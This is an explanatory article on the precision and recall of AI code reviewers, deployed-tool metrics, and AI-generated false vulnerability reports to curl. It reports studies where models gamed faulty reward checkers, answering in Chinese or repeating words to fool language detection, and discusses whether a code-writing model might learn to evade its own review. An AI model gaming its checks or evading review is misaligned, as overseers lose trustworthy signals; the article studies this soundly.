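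Following the rule can mean accepting lower precision. Suppose the reviewer has ten claims that are each 90% likely to be right and ten that are each 25% likely, all about ordinary bugs. Posting only the stronger claims gives a precision of 90%, and posting all twenty gives 57.5%. But each weaker claim is worth 2.5 minutes on average, so under the rule, the reviewer should post all twenty.

The case for precision therefore depends on a false alarm doing more harm than ten minutes of lost time, which it may if each one makes developers less willing to read the next comment. If the total harm is equivalent to losing 60 minutes, the threshold for an ordinary bug rises from 21% to 54%. The post doesn't estimate this harm. It probably also grows as false alarms accumulate, and a rule applied to one comment at a time can't account for that.

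The reviewer also has to estimate accurately how likely each claim is to be right. If it gives a claim a 40% chance when the true figure is 10%, its estimate implies that reporting the claim will save the reader 13 minutes on average, but doing so will waste 8.

### Moving along the curve and improving it

Written guidelines change the reviewer's tradeoff between precision and recall. The team's instructions ranged from reporting only critical problems that were certain to break something to reporting as many findings as possible. Developers can set their own balance in AGENTS.md, a file of instructions for a repository or one part of it. OpenAI's *Review GitHub pull requests with Codex* explains how to write these rules.

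Other changes improved the curve itself. Most earlier reviewers saw only the diff (the lines that a change adds or removes) and perhaps a little of the surrounding code. Suppose a diff deletes the line in `average` that handles an empty list. This is a bug if some other part of the program can pass it an empty list, and harmless otherwise. A reviewer that sees only the diff has to guess whether that can happen. One with access to the repository can check the code that calls `average`, and one that can run code can test it.

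When Trębacz and colleagues gave GPT-5 access to the repository and let it run code, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. Dedicated training improved the results further. In their plot, GPT-5.1-Codex has higher precision and recall than GPT-5, but it also had repository access and special supporting software, so the plot doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the model.

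OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* also reports a human evaluation of review comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. Experienced software engineers rated the comments for correctness and importance. The plots compare models on incorrect comments, high-impact comments and comments per pull request. GPT-5, with a default prompt and only the diff, found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. Comments by GPT-5-Codex, which OpenAI had trained to review code, were less likely to be incorrect or unimportant.

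Nobody had a complete list of the bugs in these projects, so the evaluation couldn't measure recall. The ratings are also uncertain. Trębacz said that even very experienced engineers struggle to judge comments on code they don't maintain. A rater who gives up after twenty minutes may mark a correct comment as wrong if confirming it takes an hour. A team that chooses its reviewer by such ratings could favour one that reports bugs that are easy to confirm.

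CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, ran its own comparison of GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5. Its *GPT 5 Codex how it solves for GPT 5s drawbacks* reports that GPT-5-Codex made about 32% fewer comments, with about 35% higher precision per comment. On 25 difficult pull requests, GPT-5-Codex passed 64% and GPT-5 passed 60%, a difference of one pull request. These figures suggest that most of the comments GPT-5-Codex dropped were bad. But 68% as many comments at 1.35 times the precision gives about 8% fewer correct comments, so it may have dropped some useful ones too.

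### Why known bugs can't judge new findings

More computing at review time can also improve the curve. To test this, Trębacz and colleagues varied how much computing GPT-5.1-Codex could use to find issues that an earlier reviewer had found in OpenAI's code and people had confirmed. The reviewer found a large share of the severe issues even with a small fraction of the computing needed to write the code. They report that more computing mostly made the reviewer's confidence more accurate and reduced false alarms, but their published plots show only recall.

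Suppose there are 100 known issues, and the reviewer finds 80 of them and makes 50 other claims. Its recall on known issues is 80%, whether or not the other claims are correct. Its precision could be anywhere from 62%, if all 50 are invented, to 100%, if they are all real bugs that everyone else missed. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that somebody has to check the new claims to find out. The test also favours reviewers that notice the same kinds of bug as the earlier reviewer.

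### What happened after deployment

By October 2025 the reviewer was reviewing more than 100,000 pull requests a day outside OpenAI and every pull request inside the company. It commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex cloud, the version of the agent that runs on OpenAI's servers. Authors changed the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of the comments on human-written pull requests. The post reports that authors addressed 52.7% of comments overall.

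An address rate isn't precision, because developers can ignore a correct comment or act on a wrong one. Here are two made-up sets of 100 comments with the same address rate:

| Correct comments | Changes after correct comments | Changes after wrong comments | Address rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 6 | 46% | 60% |
| 40 | 36 | 10 | 46% | 40% |

If every comment that isn't followed by a code change counts as an effective false positive, the rate for OpenAI's reviewer is about 47%. This figure isn't comparable to Google's 10% limit, because Google's click counts leave out most ignored warnings. Over 80% of users' reactions to OpenAI's comments were positive, but this figure has a similar weakness, since many people presumably don't react at all.

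The 36% isn't a false-alarm rate either, because some of those pull requests did have bugs. Some of the other 64% may have had bugs that the reviewer missed. The post doesn't report how often the reviewer comments on human-written pull requests.

Because the same underlying model writes and reviews code, it might learn to write code that gets past its own review. Trębacz and colleagues watch for this by comparing how often the reviewer raises useful issues in Codex's code and in people's code, and they consider it similarly effective on both. However, the address rate was lower for Codex's code, and so was recall on known issues, especially when the reviewer had little compute. Neither gap proves that the model is evading review. For example, an author may discard a pull request by Codex instead of fixing it, and the known issues in Codex's code may have been harder to find.

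Trębacz and colleagues also warn that teams may treat a review without comments as proof that the code is safe. This risk is greater with a reviewer tuned for precision, because it is designed to leave out some possible bugs. They say that fewer merged pull requests now need follow-up fixes, but they don't give figures.

In March 2026, OpenAI extended the same approach to security with Codex Security, which looks for vulnerabilities and tests them in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system, before reporting them. A successful test gives the reader concrete evidence of the flaw, so the comment takes less time to check. Techzine's *OpenAI unveils Codex Security to detect vulnerabilities in AI code* says the tool also logs findings that fail the test, so developers can check them for real vulnerabilities that it wrongly discarded.

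CIOL's *OpenAI Launches Codex Security To Find Hidden Code Vulnerabilities* reports OpenAI's figures that false positives fell by over 50% during testing and findings with exaggerated severity fell by more than 90%. A 50% fall could take the share of false findings from 80% to 40% or from 10% to 5%, and there is no figure for how many real vulnerabilities the tool missed before and after.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI joins the race in AI-assisted code security* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the tool reported 792 critical findings in 1.2 million code changes over 30 days. This rate, under 0.1%, doesn't show how many of the findings were correct, because a tool that flagged 792 changes at random would have the same rate. OpenAI nonetheless presents it as a sign that the tool produces little noise.

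### Critics that train a model

OpenAI also uses automated checks to train the models that write code. Trębacz and colleagues say these checks should catch as many mistakes as possible and can be over-sensitive, because no developer has to read their output. The checks can also use extra information about the task, while a deployed reviewer often has to guess what the programmer intended. Trębacz and colleagues argue that one critic used for both training and deployed review could fail at both.

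In a common form of training, the model writes several programs for the same task, and a critic passes or fails each one. Training then makes the programs that scored above the group's average more likely. Suppose the critic fails 90% of flawed programs and 40% of sound ones. Sound programs pass 60% of the time and flawed ones only 10%, so on average the training still favours sound programs. The gap between the two pass rates is

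J = recall − false-alarm rate

which is 0.5 here. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what happens when such errors are random. If p is the share of flawed programs, the theory gives

dp/dt = −η (J / σ) p² (1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is positive, flawed programs become rarer until they disappear, and the critic's errors only affect how long that takes. If J is negative, they take over. Experiments with a small model on Python tasks also showed a switch from learning to unlearning around J = 0.

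By this theory, false alarms do the most harm late in training because of the base-rate effect: once flawed programs are rare, most of the programs that the critic rejects are sound. If the critic never rejects a sound program, the share of flawed programs eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t², where t is the training time, so cutting that share to a tenth requires about 3.2 times as much training. With any false alarms, the share shrinks in proportion to 1/t, and the same improvement requires ten times as much.

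Real training also ends, so a delay can become a permanent loss. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) argues that reward errors worsen the final result and don't just slow progress. Gupta and Joshi attribute the disagreement partly to differences in set-up, such as a fixed amount of training and a penalty for drifting from the original model. In one study they survey, 38.5% of the answers a checker rejected were correct. Training with those mistakes gave a score of 51.8, compared with 54.5 after the researchers corrected them.

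Even so, an experiment described earlier suggested that rejecting sound work does less harm than rewarding flawed work. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) found the same pattern in models that score their own answers. Correcting every wrongly rejected answer raised final accuracy to 74.8%, but correcting only some of the wrongly accepted ones raised it more.

Gupta and Joshi cite Plesner and colleagues for the advice to prioritise precision. Under that paper's labels, high precision means passing few flawed programs, so the advice agrees with OpenAI's preference for high recall in training. But the current version of the paper says its experiment can't support a general preference for either precision or recall. Each type of error affected a whole group of programs at once. If only one type occurred, every program in the group got the same reward and the model had nothing to compare,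 so swapping the two error rates made essentially no difference to the training signal.

Real critics also make the same mistakes repeatedly, and a model can learn to avoid or exploit them. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained small models to add and subtract decimal numbers, using checkers with deliberate faults:

| Checker's fault | Result |
|---|---|
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula symbol | Slower training, similar final accuracy |
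| Rejects right answers in English | Much slower at first, then accuracy rises |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Accuracy stalls at a lower level |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | Accuracy falls almost to zero |

This supports OpenAI's view that wrong rejections do less damage. However, wrong acceptances are harmful mainly when the model can learn to trigger them. In another study that Gupta and Joshi describe, programming tests that accepted some wrong programs raised the training reward by 8.4 points but left accuracy on new problems almost unchanged.

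The checker that rejected English also shows how an over-sensitive critic can teach a model unwanted behaviour. One model learned to answer in Chinese, and another repeated English words until the language-identification software made a mistake. Both got better at arithmetic, but an English-speaking user wouldn't want either set of answers. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a generator trained too hard to satisfy its critic may produce "overly cautious or stylised outputs that frustrate users". For example, a critic that falsely objects whenever a function doesn't check its inputs would teach the generator to add needless checks. The code would still pass its tests, so the accuracy figures in these experiments wouldn't reflect the harm, but people would have to read and maintain the extra checks.

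Egashira and colleagues point out that a model can't learn a type of task at all if the critic rejects everything it produces for that task. False alarms are therefore worth reducing even when no person sees them. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) keeps a strict rule for checking mathematical answers but has a small language model re-examine some of the answers the rule rejects. The method then adjusts the training for the estimated share of wrong rejections. According to Gupta and Joshi, this improved scores by 1.2 to 2.8 points over the rule alone. The small model can also overturn correct rejections, and if the generator learns to trigger this, the resulting errors could do more harm than the original false alarms.

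## How developers respond to deployed AI code reviewers

Trębacz and colleagues judged the Codex reviewer partly by its address rate and by users' reactions. Other companies have published figures for their own reviewers. Some count the comments that developers mark as wrong, while others count thumbs up and thumbs down, closed discussions, or changes to the code. The same tool can score very well on one measure and poorly on another.

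### One hundred comments, five scores

Suppose an AI reviewer posts 100 comments, of which 40 describe problems worth fixing, 30 are nitpicks and 30 describe invented flaws. Here is a made-up record of what the developers do:

| | Real problems | Nitpicks | Invented flaws | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments posted | 40 | 30 | 30 | 100 |
| Developer marks the comment incorrect | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
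| Thumbs up | 7 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Thumbs down | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Developer changes the code | 28 | 8 | 4 | 40 |
| Developer closes the discussion | 38 | 26 | 21 | 85 |

The company could truthfully report that developers mark only 1% of comments as incorrect, that 80% of reactions are positive, that developers resolve 85% of comments, or that they change code in response to 40% of them (the address rate). Experts who relabelled all 100 comments would call 70 correct and 40 worth reading. The address rate happens to match the share worth reading, but 12 of the 40 changes followed nitpicks or invented flaws.

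The number of closed discussions is the easiest figure to misread, because a developer may close one when the problem is fixed, when the comment was wrong, or when the project won't accept a change while any discussion is open. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) treats applying a suggested edit, closing a discussion and fixing the problem as three separate outcomes. It also notes that some software now resolves comments automatically, so a "resolved" label may not reflect any developer's opinion.

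### Anthropic's figures for Claude Code Review

In March 2026, Anthropic released a code reviewer that it had already been running on nearly every internal pull request. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), several agents look for bugs in parallel, check their findings to remove false alarms, and rank the rest by severity. A review takes about 20 minutes on average and typically costs $15–25.

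The share of Anthropic's pull requests that get substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. Anthropic's AI reviewer reported issues in 84% of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines, with an average of 7.5 issues, and in 31% of those with under 50 lines, with an average of 0.5. Engineers marked less than 1% of findings as incorrect, which the company presents as a sign that they largely agree with the tool.

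But an engineer who thinks a finding is wrong can simply ignore it. The share of findings that engineers mark as incorrect is

share that are wrong × chance that somebody marks a wrong one

If engineers mark 1% of findings as wrong, the share that is actually wrong would be 2% if they mark half of the wrong findings, or 20% if they mark one in twenty. The post doesn't explain how engineers mark findings or how many they explicitly confirm, so either is possible.

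Long reviews probably make developers more likely to leave findings unanswered. The average of 0.5 issues for small pull requests must include those without findings, since any with findings would have at least one. If the average of 7.5 for large pull requests is calculated the same way, those with findings have about nine each. An engineer might fix the three that matter and merge the change without responding to the other six.

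The increase from 16% to 54% shows that more changes now get comments, but it doesn't measure whether the comments are right. The post doesn't say who decided which ones were substantive. The 31% could mean that nearly a third of Anthropic's small changes contain something worth fixing, or that some of the findings are trivial or false.

The post describes some valuable catches. In one, a routine-looking change to a single line would have broken a service's authentication, and the engineer said they wouldn't have noticed the problem. But the post gives no estimate of how many bugs the reviewer misses, and all the figures are the company's own.

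### Requiring a label on every comment

In *Automated Code Review In Practice*, Cihan, Haratian and colleagues (2024) studied how the appliance maker Beko used an AI reviewer based on Qodo's open-source PR-Agent and GPT-4. Developers had to label each comment before they could complete their pull requests. "Resolved" meant that they had implemented the suggestion, "won't fix" meant that the comment was faulty or impossible to implement, and "closed" meant that they had left it for some other reason.

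Developers at Beko labelled 73.8% of 1,408 comments on merged pull requests as resolved and 21.3% as "won't fix". Beko's tool used a much older model than Anthropic's, so the labels can't account for the whole difference between Beko's 21.3% and Anthropic's figure of under 1%. But the comparison shows why it matters whether developers have to respond to comments.

Developers can be careless when they are forced to answer, though. They labelled about 1,040 comments "resolved", but Cihan and colleagues counted only 157 commits (saved sets of changes) after the reviews, 88 of them before any person had commented. One commit can address several comments, but even if every commit was a response to the tool, each would have had to address between six and seven on average. The researchers acknowledge that some developers may have chosen "resolved" when another label was correct. The share of comments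 labelled resolved also ranged from 55% to 90% across the three projects.

The tool wrote an average of 3.65 comments per pull request, while people wrote about 0.3 both before and after it was introduced. The average time to close a pull request rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes. It rose in two projects and fell by about half in the third, so the tool may not have caused the overall increase. In a survey, one developer complained that each fix triggered another review, whose comments were often redundant. Another worried that reviewers would overlook problems because they assumed the tool would have found them.

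### Clicks, ratings and fixes at Google

*AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (Vijayvergiya, Lamblin and colleagues, 2024) describes AutoCommenter, a Google tool that checks code against the company's guides to good programming practice. Each comment links to the guideline that the code seems to violate. Google compared several measures on the tool, and the measurements are unusually thorough, but the model dates from 2022, so its accuracy is a poor guide to that of current tools.

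Developers clicked a feedback button on only about 10% of the comments they saw in code review. Google's "useful ratio", the share of those clicks that were positive, stayed around 54% in the early deployment. The researchers then asked 15 developers from other teams to rate about 370 comments that already had feedback, without showing them the original reaction. These raters judged 60% of the comments useful. The similar averages are reassuring, though the two groups may still have disagreed about many individual comments.

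The raters also helped explain the complaints. Some comments were correct but not worth acting on, such as one about a missing full stop. Others linked to a page with so many guidelines that the author couldn't tell which one applied. Some advice was out of date because the recommended way to import certain Python types changed in 2022, and much of the training data was older.

To study comments that nobody had clicked, Vijayvergiya and colleagues compared 6,000 pairs of files. Each pair had one version from when the comment appeared and one from when the author merged the change. In half of the pairs, AutoCommenter no longer made the comment on the later version. The researchers inspected 40 of these pairs by hand and found that the author had fixed the problem in 80% of them, so they estimate that developers resolve about 40% of comments. Because the sample was small, the true figure could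 easily be several points higher or lower.

By then, the useful ratio had passed 80%. At these rates, 100 comments get about eight positive clicks and two negative ones, while about 40 lead to a fix, so most developers who fix something give no feedback. A developer who doesn't click may agree or disagree with the comment. The same tool can therefore have an 80% approval rate among clicks and a 40% resolution rate across all comments.

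Google also ran a randomised experiment with about half of its developers. Those with AutoCommenter wrote code slightly faster. The researchers found no significant change in how long reviews took, how much time people actively spent on them, or how many rounds they needed, so developers can like a tool's comments even if the comments don't make reviews noticeably shorter.

### Comparing AI comments with human ones

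ByteDance, Atlassian and Uber have each compared how often developers act on comments from their AI reviewer and from people. *BitsAI-CR* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes ByteDance's reviewer, and *RovoDev Code Reviewer* (Tantithamthavorn, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes Atlassian's. Uber's figures come from a company post, *uReview* (Roy Choudhary, Mahajan and Bond, 2025).

| Reviewer | What counts as acting on an AI comment | AI comments | Human comments |
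|---|---|---|---|
| BitsAI-CR | Somebody later changes any of the flagged lines | 26.7% | 35–46% |
| RovoDev | An engineer changes the lines and resolves the issue in the next commit | 38.7% | 44.5% |
| uReview | The tool no longer makes the comment on the final code | 65% | 51% |

The rows use different tests, so they can't show which tool is best. Even within a row, the comparison with people isn't always fair.

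ByteDance's measure, the "outdated rate", counts any edit to the flagged lines, even one made for an unrelated reason. It doesn't count a fix made elsewhere. If a comment warns that `average` crashes on an empty list and the developer fixes the code that calls `average`, the flagged lines stay the same and the fix isn't counted. The 26.7% rate is the peak over 18 weeks and covers only Go code.

The outdated rate can also change independently of precision. It stayed near 15% for the first ten weeks while precision rose. It later increased as ByteDance added rules, and again when the company removed those that performed poorly. A developer disliked one correct comment, which objected to an unexplained number 100 in some code. ByteDance's coding standards discourage such numbers.

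Atlassian's 38.7% figure comes from a single week in July 2025, although the tool had posted over 54,000 comments in more than 1,900 repositories by then. A wrong comment can still be useful, like some of Google's static analysis warnings. One engineer wrote, "Good suggestion. Incorrect. But highlighted something worth commenting in the code itself."

Pull requests with RovoDev comments closed in a median of 14.4 hours, compared with 20.7 hours for those without, and had about 36% fewer human comments. But the comparison wasn't randomized, so pull requests that attract RovoDev comments may differ from the rest. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues also found that closing times and human comments both fell after the company-wide launch, which is better evidence of an effect, though other changes could have contributed. The drop in human comments may mean that the tool saved reviewers some work,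 but it may also mean that they searched less carefully, as developers seemed to in the experiment with planted problems.

Uber's figure has a different weakness. To find out whether a developer has addressed a comment, Uber runs the reviewer five more times on the final code. If none of the runs produces a similar comment, the original counts as addressed. This works well for a real problem that the tool finds reliably. But an invented flaw may fail to reappear just because it was a random mistake. If it has a probability p of recurring in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance that Uber counts it as addressed when nobody has changed anything is

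(1 − p)^5

This is 59% if p is 10%, 33% if p is 20%, and 3% if p is 50%. The measure therefore favors the least reproducible false alarms most.

Uber's comparison with people also uses a stricter test for the human comments. The 51% counts only comments that the author both considered to describe a bug and addressed. A human suggestion for a clearer name wouldn't pass this test even if the author adopted it. The claim that uReview "significantly exceeds" human reviewers is therefore doubtful. (By a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), Uber's figure had reached 67%, on about 25,000 comments a week.)

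Ratings from Uber's engineers are also positive, with 75% of rated comments marked useful. How informative this figure is depends on how many engineers rate comments. At Atlassian, engineers rarely clicked the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons. *HalluJudge* (2026), which tests a hallucination detector on RovoDev's comments, started from 2,000 comments and obtained feedback for 557 (28%). Even if that rate is typical, most comments are never rated.

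### AI comments on public projects

Researchers outside these companies can use public code repositories to check what developers do, but here too the answer depends on the measure. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, analysed 54,713 comments by GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Codex in 341 Python projects. They counted a comment as useful mainly if a person had marked its thread as resolved, but also in some cases where the developer had replied that the problem was fixed. After they removed comments resolved by AI agents, 37,512 of the remaining 53,086 (71%) were useful by this definition.

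Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, applied a stricter test to 300 projects. They counted a suggestion as adopted only if a later change addressed it and that change was still there when the author merged the code. By this standard, developers adopted 16.6% of suggestions from AI agents and 56.5% of those from people.

The two studies cover different projects and tools, so the stricter test can't explain the whole drop from 71% to 17%. The test also can't by itself explain the gap between AI agents and people, because Zhong and colleagues applied it to both. Some of that gap may come from authority, since a human reviewer can often withhold approval until the author makes a change, while an author who ignores a bot may face no consequences.

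Adopting a suggestion doesn't necessarily improve the code either. Code grew more in size and complexity after developers adopted an AI agent's suggestion than after they adopted a human's. Some of this growth may be useful, such as an added check for missing values, but a reviewer that suggests needless checks would also make code longer and more complex.

Between 85% and 87% of reviews started by AI agents ended after the first comment. Cynthia and colleagues similarly found that only 1,056 of 15,652 unresolved comments, about 7%, had received a reply. In the 470 of these discussions they examined, the most common reasons for leaving a comment unresolved were that the suggestion was incorrect or that the developer had written the code that way on purpose. The comments without replies may have gone unresolved for different reasons, because a developer who takes the time to argue probably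 cares more about the comment than one who ignores it.

A reviewer may correctly describe what the code does but object to something the team chose deliberately. Such a comment fails even though it is neither a hallucination nor a nitpick. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) found that developers rejected 56.3% of the CodeRabbit reviews it examined, mainly because the suggestions were invalid or didn't fit the project's coding practices. Invalid suggestions had become less common since the tool's release, while the share that clashed with coding practices had grown. A more capable model may make fewer invalid suggestions, but it can't account for unwritten preferences unless somebody supplies them.

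In Cynthia and colleagues' data, an inline code suggestion was the strongest predictor that a developer would resolve a comment, and developers were less likely to resolve long, complex comments. Ready-made edits may help developers act on good advice. Another possible explanation is that simple problems are easier both to fix and to write an edit for.

### Benchmarks of review agents

Unlike clicks and code changes, benchmarks can measure missed problems. But they need an answer key, and the choice of key greatly affects the scores.

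*CodeReviewBench* (2026) uses real pull requests that bots have reviewed. Precision is about 60% and recall about 41%. Recall is slightly lower for projects with more contributors. *CodeReviewBench* suggests this may be because larger teams are more selective about the suggestions they act on. If so, the score partly reflects developers' choices. For pull requests with at least two human reviewers, precision falls to 55% and recall to 37%.

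After the bot's review, 61% of pull requests in the paper's data had no further commits, and 84% had no comment from anyone other than the author. Such pull requests give little evidence of whether a bot's suggestion was wrong, correct but ignored, or never read.

Scores can be much lower when researchers match comments against a list of known issues. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) compares its own tool with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code:

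| Reviewer | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCodeReview, with various models | 25–38% | 12–20% |
| Claude Code, with Claude 4.6 Opus or Qwen3.7-Max | 7–8% | 23–29% |
| Claude Code, with Claude 4.8 Opus | 16% | 13% |

At 7–8% precision, there are about twelve unmatched comments for every matched one, compared with at most three at 25–38%. Some of the unmatched comments may be correct, as in OpenAI's test with known issues, so the true precision is probably higher. The tool's developers ran the comparison themselves, so an independent test would be useful.

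In the two Claude rows, Claude Code had about twice the precision but roughly half the recall with the newer model. A team that updates the model behind its reviewer may get a very different balance between false alarms and missed bugs, even if it keeps the same instructions. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* therefore recommends that teams monitor review quality and adjust the reviewer's set-up periodically, and suggests that they build benchmarks from their own repositories.

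*CR-Bench* (2026) adds a usefulness rate and a signal-to-noise ratio to the usual precision and recall. It cites feedback from engineers that noisy comments make them less productive and less willing to adopt review agents.

### What a second model removes

Most of these products generate more comments than they show. A common filter is a second model that checks each comment before a developer sees it, much like DeepSeek's meta-verifier. Of these companies, only ByteDance has published precision and recall with and without such a filter.

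In BitsAI-CR, one model looks for violations of 219 review rules, and another decides whether to keep each comment. Sun and colleagues tested the system on 767 code samples with a problem and 630 without. The filter raised precision from 57% to 66% and lowered recall from 46% to 40%. Assuming one known problem per flawed sample, the published percentages imply these counts:

| Type of problem | Real problems found, before filter | After filter | False alarms, before filter | After filter |
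|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code defects | 132 | 102 | 113 | 46 |
| Maintainability and readability | 179 | 166 | 129 | 95 |
| Security | 20 | 19 | 14 | 12 |
| Performance | 18 | 18 | 7 | 7 |
| All | 349 | 305 | 263 | 160 |

The filter removed 103 false alarms and 44 correct comments. Removing the same number of comments at random would have lost about 84 correct ones, so the filter did better than chance. But 30 of the 44 correct comments it removed were about code defects. It discarded 23% of the first model's correct comments about defects and only 7% of those about maintainability, so the overall recall figure understates the loss for a team that mostly cares about bugs.

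The counts depend on another language model, which decided whether each comment matched the known problem. A correct comment about something else would presumably count as a false alarm.

ByteDance also tested whether the filter should give its verdict before or after its reasoning. With the verdict first, the filter had 77% precision and kept 69% of the correct comments. With the reasoning first, it had 66% precision and kept 82%, but took 31 seconds per comment instead of 1.7. The company chose the faster version, partly because it valued precision more than recall.

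Using a second model to check comments doesn't always help much. Atlassian had GPT-4o mini check whether each RovoDev comment was consistent with the code change, but this had minimal effect on how closely the comments matched human ones, which is how Tantithamthavorn and colleagues judged the results. The check may still have removed some hallucinations that this comparison didn't measure.

*OpenCodeReview* uses a more cautious filter that removes a comment only if the diff directly contradicts it. If a comment says that `average` never returns a value, the filter can delete it because the diff contains the `return` line. It would keep a comment that some other part of the program might pass an empty list, because the diff can't show whether that happens. The paper says this preserves correct comments about code outside the diff, but its comparison of whole systems doesn't show how much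 the filter contributed.

### Learning from past reactions

Atlassian uses a small language model to filter out RovoDev comments that seem unlikely to lead to a code change. It trained the model on more than 50,000 earlier comments, each labelled by whether it had led to a change. Atlassian calls the resolution rate its "north star" metric and likens it to precision.

Unlike the consistency check, this ranker clearly brought RovoDev's comments closer to human ones. It is also easy to train, because nobody has to label comments by hand. But like Amazon's fix rate, it favours problems that are easy to fix, so it may rank a suggestion to rename a variable above a warning about a rare crash. Atlassian also judges the tool by its resolution rate, which would improve even if the ranker discarded comments about important bugs. The study doesn't report how many correct comments the ranker removes.

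Suppressing whole types of comment carries a similar risk. Uber tags each comment with a category and hides categories that engineers have disliked, such as minor readability and logging suggestions. ByteDance may retire a rule if its comments are accurate but developers rarely change the code. At ByteDance, developers changed the flagged lines after 32% of comments about spelling errors but only 12% of those about SQL injection, a serious security hole. The 12% figure is very uncertain because comments about SQL injection were less than 0.1% of the total. Still, a company that applied one cut-off to every category might keep the spelling comments and drop the security ones.

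Google's results were more encouraging. Hiding comments about 17 guidelines would have raised the useful ratio on past comments from 54% to 66% by developers' clicks and from 60% to 74% by independent ratings. The independent raters judged whether comments were correct as well as actionable, so the improvement probably didn't come only from pleasing the developers who click. Google also hid comments about five more guidelines and rewrote many of the summaries in the comments, which together brought the ratio to its 80% target. The researchers say this didn't require major sacrifices, but they didn't measure how many valid comments they hid.

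A high confidence threshold can hide many correct comments. Google at first showed only comments that the model scored above 0.98. In a sample of several hundred results, around 80% of the predictions below that threshold were correct. The model also gave higher scores to comments about some guidelines than others, whether or not the comments were correct. Google therefore set a separate threshold for each guideline. Uber varies its thresholds by programming language and type of comment.

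Voting is another option. The tool reviews the same change several times and posts only the comments that recur. Uber's five extra runs aren't a vote of this kind, because they take place after the developer has finished and only measure what happened. Anthropic's agents search in parallel, but its post describes a verification step and no vote. Here is how a rule of two votes out of three would work with made-up numbers and independent reviews:

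| Comment | Chance of appearing in one review | Chance of at least two votes in three |
|---|---|---|
| Easy bug | 60% | 65% |
| Hard bug | 20% | 10% |
| Random invented flaw | 15% | 6% |
| Persistent invented flaw | 80% | 90% |

The vote removes more than half of the random false alarms and slightly increases the chance of reporting the easy bug. But it halves the chance of reporting the hard one, which the author is probably least likely to notice alone. If the model is consistently wrong about something, such as how division works in Python 3, repeating the review only makes the false comment more likely to appear.

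## Invented vulnerabilities in AI-written security reports

Uber and Google run AI reviewers on their own code, so false alarms waste their own time. But anyone can ask a language model to find security flaws in somebody else's program and send the results to its maintainers. The maintainers, often volunteers, then have to work out whether the flaws exist.

curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, received so many bad reports that it stopped paying for good ones. Its developers can't safely ignore a report that might be true, because phones, cars, televisions and servers all use curl, with over twenty billion installations in total.

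### Hours of work to refute one report

In 2019, curl started a bug bounty, which pays people who report real vulnerabilities. By July 2025 it had paid over $90,000 for 81 of them, and Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, had long considered it a success. But in 2025 the reports got much worse. Stenberg wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that about 20% of that year's reports were "AI slop" and only about 5% had turned out to describe genuine vulnerabilities. Many of the 21 reports he lists as examples allege memory errors, a common source of real vulnerabilities in C programs such as curl.

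Models didn't necessarily invent the other 75%. Stenberg also complained of "human slop", though he often suspected that a model had helped to write it. The 5% is therefore the precision of all reports to curl, written with or without AI, and we can't use it to tell how often the models were wrong.

Three or four of the seven people on curl's security team spent between half an hour and three hours each on every report, for a total of 1.5 to 12 person-hours. If 19 out of 20 reports are bad, the team spends roughly 30 to 230 person-hours on bad reports for every real vulnerability. Stenberg works on curl full time, but he pointed out that some of his colleagues might have only three hours a week for it.

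Refuting a report takes a long time because the sender can allege that a line of code is dangerous without giving an input that triggers the problem. A maintainer then has to examine every way the program could reach that line. The same difficulty makes false alarms hard to avoid in static analysis. Models also make the reports longer. In the week covered by the last 2025 issue of the newsletter *Daniel's week* (December 27, 2025), curl received nine reports and confirmed one. Some of the reports took a lot of time to debunk, and the longest was 736 lines.

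### What a bounty pays for

OpenAI's rule for posting a review comment subtracts the reader's cost of checking it and the harm of a false alarm. A bounty hunter pays neither. If a report costs c to write, the reward is R, and the report has a probability p of being genuine, sending it is profitable when

p > c / R

curl's average reward was about $1,100. If a model can produce a report for $5, including the sender's time, the report is worth sending when it has more than about a 0.45% chance of being genuine, or one in 220. At that rate, the curl team would need at least 330 hours to find one real vulnerability. The sender can also earn more by sending another report than by checking the last one.

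HackerOne, the platform that handled curl's reports, lowers a user's reputation when a project closes a report as not applicable. Stenberg thinks this deters only experienced users, since a new one can simply open another account. Others suggested a fee that senders would get back if the report was a proper one. With a fee F, the threshold becomes

p > (c + F) / (R + F)

A $50 fee would raise it from 0.45% to about 4.8%. The sender would then bear some of the cost of a false alarm, so the formula has the same form as the one for review comments. Stenberg agreed that a fee would slow people down, but he thought it was hostile for an open project, and neither curl nor HackerOne had a way to collect it.

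Bounties usually pay more for severe flaws, so they also reward exaggeration. LWN's *Stenberg: The end of the curl bug-bounty program* quotes Stenberg's January 2026 announcement that the bounty would end, in which he complained that reporters "twist whatever they find into something horribly bad" and rarely help to improve curl.

The bounty closed on February 1, 2026. Reports became less frequent at first, but according to *Daniel's week* (February 12, 2026), some AI slop still arrived. Stenberg had thought removing the money might not be enough, because many senders seemed to believe they were helping. He also knew the change might drive away some skilled researchers.

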